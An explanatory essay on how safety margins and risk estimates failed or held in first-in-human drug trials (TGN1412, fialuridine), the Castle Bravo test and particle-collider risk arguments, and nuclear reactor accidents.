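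In November 2005, four months before the trial, Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that a drug may be so specific to its human target that it has little effect in the animals used for safety tests, and that this is true of most antibodies of TGN1412's type. The Royal Statistical Society thought the root cause of the failure might be that TeGenero had not looked far enough into why the drug seemed to stimulate only regulatory T cells, when most T cells carry CD28.

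A proxy can also fail because a test is too short, even if it allows a wide margin in dose. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that several species had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study of 43 patients, who took it for two or four weeks, showed no sign of liver damage at first examination. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the trial, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five died. The drug had been building up in their DNA. When researchers later gave it to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B, the animals did not become ill until about the 12th week.

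### Starting from the smallest effect

Whether human cells in a dish are a better guide than monkeys depends on how the test is done. Attarwala reports that TGN1412 had passed conventional tests on human white blood cells before the trial. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes new tests in which researchers fixed the antibody in place before exposing human cells to it. The cells then multiplied and released large amounts of cytokines, as they had in the volunteers. The researchers concluded that such tests would have predicted the reaction, and that the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulates the immune system most.

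Sims recommends using human data of this kind to estimate the *minimal anticipated biological effect level*, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, good or bad. The older method looks for the highest dose that seems safe, and this one for the lowest that seems active. One way to estimate it is to work out how many of the drug's targets a dose would occupy:

1. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg for a man of 70 kg. In his 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre.
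2. TGN1412 occupies half of the CD28 receptors at a concentration of 1.88 nanomoles per litre.
3. The share occupied is therefore about 18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88), or roughly 90%.

Occupying 90% of receptors may be acceptable for a drug that blocks them, but Sims suggests that less than 10% may be more appropriate for a drug that activates CD28, which means a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg. A second estimate uses the lowest concentration at which TGN1412's parent mouse antibody made human T cells multiply in the laboratory.

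| Basis for the starting dose | Dose (mg/kg) | Compared with the dose given |
|---|---|---|
| No observed harm in monkeys, standard factor of 10 | 1.6 | 16 times higher |
| No observed harm in monkeys, TeGenero's factor of 160 | 0.1 | the dose given |
| Smallest effect of the parent antibody on human cells | about 0.003 | about 30 times lower |
| 10% of receptors occupied | about 0.001 | 100 times lower |

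To get from the monkey data to 0.001 mg/kg, TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 16,000. No custom or guideline would have led it to choose one that large.

The minimal-effect method also depends on a proxy and can fail too. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* concerns a cancer drug that links T cells to tumour cells so that the T cells kill the tumour cells. The researchers warn that, for drugs of this kind, a dose that occupies 10% of receptors is often close to the highest that patients can tolerate, and sometimes above it. In the laboratory, ERY974 began killing cells at a tiny fraction of the concentration needed to occupy 10% of its receptors on T cells. The rule that would have made TGN1412 a hundred times safer could therefore be dangerous for ERY974. Measuring cell killing directly gave the researchers a starting dose of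 4.9 nanograms per kilogram, while the older method, based on animals, gave 3.2. They chose 3. Close agreement between two methods with different weaknesses supports a dose better than a large safety factor applied to either one alone.

### New rules for first trials

At the end of 2006, a group of experts appointed by the British government recommended new safeguards, including a broader approach to calculating doses and giving new drugs to volunteers one after another (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*). The Royal Statistical Society also wanted every trial plan to justify the interval between volunteers. It wanted developers to state in advance how many adverse reactions they expected at each dose, so that others could check the developers' confidence against a number.

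The European Medicines Agency adopted its first guideline on first-in-human trials in July 2007. An early draft set criteria for "high-risk" drugs, which would face special precautions. Companies objected to the label, and PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition* reports that in the final version the agency instead asked developers to identify and plan for each drug's risk factors. This was arguably an improvement as well as a concession, because a fixed category protects only against the dangers its drafters foresaw.

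A later trial, in Rennes, France, went wrong in a different way in January 2016, when one volunteer died and five went to hospital, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials* reports. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* notes that researchers had already tested other drugs with the same target in people. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* reports that the death occurred in the part of the trial where volunteers took the drug repeatedly, whereas earlier rules had focused on making a single dose safe. With repeated doses, a drug can accumulate and begin to affect things other than its target.

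The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers the whole course of a trial. For healthy volunteers, the starting dose should normally be lower than the dose expected to produce the drug's intended action. The more doubtful the animal evidence, the stronger the case for basing the starting dose on the smallest expected effect. Developers generally then reduce the dose further by a safety factor. The guideline also warns that a drug may affect animals and humans differently even when its target is closely matched in both.

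In each new dose group, one person should normally receive the drug before the rest, and researchers should review the results before continuing. They should raise the dose in smaller steps where the effect rises steeply with dose, and set a maximum exposure in advance. Dosing stops after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

Like carrying lifeboats, dosing one person first limits the number of people hurt whatever the cause of the harm, as long as the harm appears before the next person is dosed. The first volunteer still bears the full risk. The precaution would have worked well for TGN1412, where symptoms began after about an hour. It would have done little for the patients on fialuridine, whose livers failed after months, unless researchers had waited months between patients.

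### The cost of starting low

Very low starting doses slow research down. Going from 0.001 to 0.1 mg/kg takes seven steps if researchers double the dose each time, or five if they triple it, and each step needs another group of volunteers and another review. Under the FDA's guide, doses should let a trial reach its aims reasonably quickly. The European Medicines Agency also notes that a heavily diluted drug can stick to the walls of its container or tubing, so the volunteer receives less than the researchers think.

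For healthy volunteers this objection is fairly weak, because they don't need the drug and lose nothing if it has no effect. It is much stronger for someone with advanced cancer, who may have time for only one experimental treatment and could spend it on a dose too small to work. Because the right margin depends partly on what a person loses by waiting, the guideline allows higher starting doses in patients with severe disease. If the disease is life-threatening, researchers may exceed the highest dose they tested in animals if they can justify it.

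The delay from a slow start also has to be weighed against the delay from an accident. TeGenero collapsed after the trial, and more than five years passed before anyone gave the drug to people again. TheraMAB bought the rights, renamed the drug TAB08 and used a new test on human cells to set a starting dose. According to DecenTrialz's *Open Label Phase 1 Pharmacokinetics and Tolerability Study of Single TAB08 Administration*, a trial registry entry, 31 people took part in a study in Yaroslavl, Russia, between November 2011 and June 2013. The researchers first tested each volunteer's blood cells and excluded anyone whose cells produced high levels of inflammatory cytokines.

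The doses were far lower than in London, and BioCentury's *CD28 superagonist TGN1412 returns to the clinic as TAB08* (2015) reports that the study ended without adverse effects. TheraMAB then began giving the drug to patients with rheumatoid arthritis in increasing weekly doses. According to an editorial quoted by the medical news site the limbic, the drug's return proves that researchers can test risky drugs safely if they understand in enough detail how the drugs work and have laboratory tests that accurately predict their effects in people.

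## The Castle Bravo bomb test and the safety of particle colliders

TeGenero's arithmetic was correct, but its calculation failed because it started from monkeys, whose cells did not react as human cells did. Physicists can make the same kind of error, even with well-tested theories and strong reasons to be careful. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was at least two and a half times as powerful as the designers expected, because they had left a nuclear reaction out of their model. Researchers later cited the test when they asked how far to trust calculations showing that a particle collider will not destroy the Earth.

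### The Bravo test

According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers expected a yield of five to six megatons, equivalent to five or six million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which neutrons convert into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would be inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, and the extra tritium greatly increased the yield.

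Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call this a failure of the model. The designers understood the theory, but their model of the bomb omitted one of the reactions that would occur inside it, so rechecking the calculations would not have revealed the error.

Within hours, radioactive fallout reached people on the atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, and the task force running the test evacuated them. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate in *Castle Bravo* that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Its 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

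The task force had closed off a "Danger Area" of about 335 by 150 miles. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that its purpose was to stop foreign powers from learning the yields, though later writers often assumed that people outside it should have been safe. Its eastern edge ran just west of Ailingnae, an atoll where the people of Rongelap fished and gathered breadfruit. For fallout, the task force used a separate sector, which was 15 miles wide at the test site and fanned out at an angle of 30 degrees for 500 miles. The winds determined its direction, and it was not allowed to include inhabited islands.

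Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Bravo would have contaminated the islands even at its expected yield, contrary to the usual view that the unexpected yield caused the contamination. The size of a mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on yield, and the cloud from a later 7-megaton test was 45 miles across within ten minutes. The high-altitude winds also differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Because the bomb stood on a reef, its cloud carried heavy coral particles that fell nearby.

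The 15-megaton yield did not exceed the maximum that the designers had calculated at the task force's request. They did not expect the bomb to reach that maximum, but they wanted planners to allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had positioned aircraft to survive an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

Kunkle worked at the laboratory that designed the bomb and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so their defence of the planners calls for some caution. If they are right, the safety margin for the bomb's yield protected the aircrews even though the best estimate was badly wrong. But the margin for distance and wind direction, which the islanders depended on, was too small for a cloud of that size and an ordinary error in the wind forecast.

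### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Their example assumes a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The first part of the sum is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

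The same reasoning applies to a claim that disaster is impossible. Such a claim makes the first part zero but leaves the second untouched.

This correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small and the stakes are very high. If the calculated risk is 10%, an extra one in a million makes no practical difference, and nobody would redesign a house over an extra one in a million chance of fire. Doubts about an argument can also lower a risk estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall.

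To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. In one analysis of a medical database, journals had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. The analysts estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws could be higher. But some retractions are for misconduct, and physics may be less prone to error than medicine, so these rates are only a rough guide to the chance that a collider safety report is flawed.

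Ord and colleagues also estimated how often people make simple mistakes. In hospitals, where a wrong dose can kill, about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess.

A calculation with no arithmetic mistakes can still give the wrong answer because its model is flawed, as Bravo's was, or because the theory behind the model is wrong. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. Engineers can find slips by repeating a calculation and sometimes find a gap in a model by building another, but an error in a theory everyone accepts is much harder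 to find.

### Brookhaven and the cosmic-ray argument

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. After some members of the public expressed alarm, the laboratory asked physicists to examine three possible disasters. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered whether a collision might:

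- create a black hole that swallowed the Earth;
- tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached;
- produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

Physicists who assessed collider safety found the gravitational effects of collisions far too weak to make a black hole. A dangerous strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, would require four unlikely conditions to hold together: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, those lumps carry negative charge, and a collision can make them. A hot collision is also a poor place to form a cold, dense object, and physicists have compared it to making an ice cube in a furnace.

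The reviewers also used evidence that depends less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have collided with matter for billions of years. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and about 2 × 10²² times at RHIC's energy. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

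In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz drew a similar conclusion from observations of exploding stars. Strangelets made in space would eventually have ended up in new stars and blown them up, so the number of explosions observed limits how often this can happen.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent examined how much reassurance these arguments gave. He multiplied the upper limits on the risk by a world population of six billion. The table applies the same calculation to each limit.

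| Evidence and assumption | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron at the lower energy is a good guide | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon: only nuclei about as heavy as gold hitting iron count, at the lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: only iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy counts | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
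| Moon: only collisions between two nuclei about as heavy as gold count | no useful limit | unknown |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. The Brookhaven reviewers had originally said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They had compared the number of collisions on the Moon with the number needed to make disaster at RHIC likely, but to show that RHIC was safe, they also had to rule out a small chance of disaster. After Kent's criticism, they withdrew the phrase "a comfortable margin of error", tightened the limits tenfold, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient by themselves.

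Ord and colleagues add that the argument from exploding stars takes about 30 steps. If each step has just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. This is the chance that the argument contains an error, not the chance of disaster, but it is far too high to take a calculated limit of 1 in 50 million at face value.

### Evidence from survivors

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* pointed out a gap in the reasoning. Nobody could observe that the Earth had been destroyed, so however common such disasters were, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems.

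One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice it. The other planets are still there, and astronomers can see many very old stars. This method works for black holes and strangelets, but not for a collapse of empty space, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and no one could see it before it reached them.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to address that case. If collapses were frequent, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. They concluded that such disasters strike any given place at most about once in a billion years. Assuming that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

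Kent soon challenged the correction in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, arguing that a planet's late formation is evidence only if the disaster would also have stopped the planet from forming. An asteroid, for instance, cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist. This objection seems weaker for a collapse of empty space, which would have destroyed the region even before the Earth formed. Kent also doubts the factor of 1,000, which could be as low as 10 under more cautious assumptions. This second objection applies to every scenario.

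Ord and colleagues treat the episode as direct evidence that expert safety arguments can contain unnoticed flaws. The corrected risk estimate was still tiny, so the episode does not show that the collider was dangerous.

### CERN and the dead stars

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned a safety report on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003 and an update in 2008. Both found no basis for any conceivable threat. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays have already caused collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

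When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, however, the particles it creates keep moving very fast and may pass through the Earth. The LHC collides two beams head-on, so the particles they create can be much slower, and the Earth's gravity might hold some of them. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence that the LHC is safe if a particle does harm only by staying in the Earth.

This mattered most for microscopic black holes, which the LHC might produce if space has extra dimensions. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined them by repeatedly assuming that their previous argument was wrong:

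1. Black holes this small should decay almost instantly. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes radiate energy away, and physicists have since derived the effect in several ways, though no experiment had detected it directly.
2. If they don't decay, most should carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived for billions of years.
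3. If they are somehow both stable and neutral, they could pass through the Earth and the Sun. They would stop in white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, and consume them from within. Astronomers observe such stars that are more than a billion years old.

The third argument has its own margin. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions begin to strengthen gravity. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to do any harm. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs should already have disappeared. Every possible distance falls under at least one of these results, and distances between 1.5 and 20 nanometres fall under both. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, and both assumptions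 made their conclusion harder to reach.

Among dead stars, only certain white dwarfs provide good evidence that the LHC is safe. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the strong magnetic fields of neutron stars can slow cosmic rays until their collisions are weaker than the LHC's. The fields of some white dwarfs do the same, and other white dwarfs may not be dense enough to trap a black hole.

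### Independent arguments

Several arguments can protect a conclusion in the way that several barriers protect against an accident. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both will fail only once in a million cases. But arguments can also have the equivalent of a common-cause failure. If both rely on a premise that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, they will fail together at least once in 10,000 cases, which is a hundred times as often.

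The three arguments about black holes are fairly independent. The first relies on quantum theory and the third mostly on astronomy and the behaviour of ordinary matter. The first two are linked because a black hole would lose its charge through a process very similar to the one that makes it decay. If physicists are wrong about decay, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too, so the black holes would stay charged and the second argument would hold. All the arguments from stars and planets still assume that cosmic-ray collisions resemble those in a collider.

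The arguments about strangelets are less independent. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that observation alone cannot set a limit on the risk. The Moon's survival is poor evidence if strangelets formed there would move so fast that they broke up in the soil. Exploding stars are poor evidence if strangelets decay after a fraction of a second, which is too soon to reach a star but long enough to do harm on Earth. Neither argument would rule out a strangelet with both properties. Jaffe and colleagues reply that these assumptions have no physical motivation, and that accepting them would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely to form.

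Later data closed part of the gap. RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are similar in size to iron, and Ellis and colleagues report that the same furnace-like model described the results for both copper and gold. The particles' speeds also supported what the Brookhaven reviewers had assumed about the Moon.

Arguments can also depend on the same people. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both the study of black holes and, with four others, the CERN review that relied on it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Even three fully independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would all be flawed about once in a billion cases, so they could not justify a number that small without further evidence. Ord and colleagues recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations. They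 also recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a devil's advocate team tries to show that a danger exists.

### Limits of the formula

The formula depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to find. The table varies only this number, keeping the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
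|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The result can be alarming or negligible depending on the value in the first column, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a high value needs as much justification as a low one. Ord and colleagues admit there is very little basis for choosing a value, so they ask how low it would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and wanted further analysis before the LHC started. The formula is more useful for showing what a safety report has not proved than for producing a better estimate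 of the risk.

Another objection is that nobody can prove any action perfectly safe, so this reasoning could block every experiment. Critics say the same of the precautionary principle. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. That answer works for pencils, but someone still has to decide when a mechanism is plausible enough to investigate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

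Kent accepts that strict limits might delay or prevent some experiments, and that new physics might one day save many lives. Kent proposes agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it, and then reducing the remaining doubts through further theory and cautious early runs.

An early run can let physicists check a key assumption while taking very little of the total risk. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC's first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei to provide a first check of the furnace model behind their argument on strangelets. They also expected the LHC to produce roughly 200 billion such collisions in total, about as many as RHIC. If each collision carries the same risk, the first thousand carry about one 200-millionth of the total. Unlike dosing one volunteer before the rest, a short first run would not limit the harm if a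 disaster happened.

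## Nuclear reactors: layered defences and calculated accident rates

Nuclear engineers can roughly check their risk estimates against an accident record, which collider physicists cannot do because no collider has caused a disaster. The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), and five large ones have melted down. Regulators have also used both approaches to safety on the same reactors. They first required several layers of protection, and after 1975 they increasingly calculated how often those layers would fail.

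### Five layers

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction but not the heat. Radioactive atoms in the fuel keep decaying, at first giving off a few per cent of the reactor's full power, and if nothing carries this heat away, the fuel melts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on *defence in depth* to keep the radioactive material in. As the NRC's *Defense in Depth* recounts, the term comes from the First World War, when armies replaced a single front line with a deep network of trenches. In a typical plant, the layers are:

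1. the fuel, ceramic pellets sealed in metal rods;
2. the steel reactor vessel and its cooling system;
3. a containment building of steel and concrete;
4. distance from large towns;
5. emergency plans for sheltering or evacuating people.

The NRC (2016) quotes a 1957 report stating that even the destruction of the core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached." Regulators also set a *design basis*, the accidents and natural hazards that a plant must withstand. For years, they were most concerned with a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes.

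*The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), by the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, explained that engineers had used the layers mainly to compensate for uncertainty about how accidents progress. But defence in depth gives no obvious way to decide how many layers are enough. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that the term had no consistent definition.

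### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to calculate the risk. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety advisers, was persuaded but uneasy. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

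The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took sixty people three years and used event trees and fault trees to follow thousands of possible accidents. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It put the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards at about 1 in 3 million, so fewer than one melt in a hundred would be that deadly. It also estimated that an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many.

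Rasmussen's team gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. It admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it had probably not missed one that would significantly change the total.

Critics disputed the study, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and said the NRC should use it more. The group could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Data were sparse, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study had dealt poorly with common-cause failures. It had also given too little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, which would make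 its risk estimate too high.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated several of these problems. It disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours, when their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Workers saved the reactor by repairing the valves and adding water with a pump meant for another purpose. The Rasmussen team treated the four valves' delayed failure as a matter of chance and calculated a 63% probability that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same formula would give a car that travels 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of travelling 500 on the next one.

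*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study's risk estimate. Drawing on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, it argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, and could have understated it by a factor of four at most.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The agency still supported using the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents.

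### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators then cut back the emergency cooling, which turned a minor fault into severe damage to the core. According to the Commission, a light in the control room had misled them because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

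Regulators and designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks and assumed that a plant able to survive those could handle anything smaller. But a large break develops so fast that machines must respond automatically, while a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to intervene and make mistakes. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned that operators might turn off the emergency cooling in just this way, but nobody sent the operators new instructions.

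Before the Three Mile Island accident, the Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. In an NRC account also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, credits the accident with rescuing probabilistic risk assessment. Investigators then urged the NRC to use the method more widely.

The containment also worked, holding most of the radioactive material. One projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths among two million people nearby at 0.7. The outer layers were much weaker. The plant's owner had to plan for protecting residents only within two miles, yet during the accident NRC officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away. Nearby towns had almost no detailed plans.

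### When barriers fail together

Suppose a radioactive release requires three barriers to fail, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands (100 × 100 × 100). Lewis and colleagues noted that such a system also lets engineers learn from its partial failures. In 10,000 demands, each barrier would fail about 100 times, while the chance of a release would be only about 1%.

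If a single event, such as a fire or flood, also defeats all three barriers once in 1,000 demands, the total probability that all three fail is about 1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000, or roughly one in 1,000.

| Chance that each barrier fails | Chance of the common cause | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | none | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
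| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |

Making the common cause a hundred times rarer cuts the risk here by a factor of about ninety, while making every barrier ten times more reliable barely reduces it. The same is true of any set of safeguards, including those around an AI model. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended defending against the initiating events, and listed eight kinds, including "Floods, tsunamis".

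### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started powering the cooling systems. A tsunami reached the plant less than an hour later.

The plant's original design allowed for a wave of 3.1 metres. In 2002 its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level, which seemed to leave a generous margin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say* (2011), inspectors believed the waves had reached about 15 metres (49 feet).

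Seawater flooded most of the generators, the switchgear that distributed their power, and some of the backup batteries. The plant had several ways to cool its reactors, but most of them needed electricity for pumps, valves or instruments. Without cooling, all three cores melted. Steam and hydrogen built up, the containments leaked, and explosions wrecked the buildings around them. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The fuel rods, the vessels and the containments all needed cooling to stay intact, so the loss of power threatened every physical barrier at once.

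Neither approach protected the plant. The Japan Times (2015) reports that investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) criticised TEPCO and the regulators for failing to act on a known risk of large tsunamis, and found that nobody had fully assessed the plant's weaknesses using probabilistic methods. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The trade news service NucNet quotes the IAEA's finding that people in Japan widely assumed an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable".

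Even a crude calculation would have shown the danger. If a wave high enough to flood the generators comes once in 1,000 years and flooding usually leads to a meltdown, the risk from tsunamis alone is close to 1 in 1,000 per year, about twenty times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for all causes. Analysts could have argued about how often such waves come, but the risk would have been acceptable only if they were very rare.

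The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake's centre, and the wave there reached about 13 metres. Its builders had put it on ground 14.8 metres above the sea. The earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the wave, and the reactors shut down safely.

### Cliff-edge effects

Engineers call it a *cliff-edge effect* when a slightly larger load causes a much worse outcome. An overloaded steel beam often bends before it breaks, which gives some warning. By contrast, a wave that reaches a plant's generators can disable them all, though a slightly lower one would do them no harm. A safety margin measures how much the load can increase before such a failure, but not how bad the failure would be.

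After 2011, regulators tried to make plants withstand more extreme events and to limit the harm if their defences failed. European regulators ran "stress tests" to estimate how far conditions could exceed each plant's design basis before reaching a cliff edge, where a slightly worse event would cause a much worse accident. Japanese plants added higher sea walls, watertight doors, filtered vents and mobile generators on high ground. The NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and operators bought portable pumps and generators, with spare sets at two national depots.

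A portable pump is like a lifeboat in that it can help regardless of what caused the loss of power. But workers must reach the plant and connect the pump in time, and the fuel in Fukushima's first reactor began to melt within hours. Adding equipment is also not enough if one flood can reach all of it. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* reproduces recommendations in which the IAEA called for layers of defence that differ from one another and that no single hazard can threaten all at once. The IAEA also wanted instruments that keep working in severe accidents, because the operators at Fukushima had little idea of the reactors' condition.

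### Calculated and observed rates

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implies about one melt in the world's 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Five reactor cores have melted, in three major accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The table shows how surprising this record would be if the estimate were right.

| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
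|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors in the United States, in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Major accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

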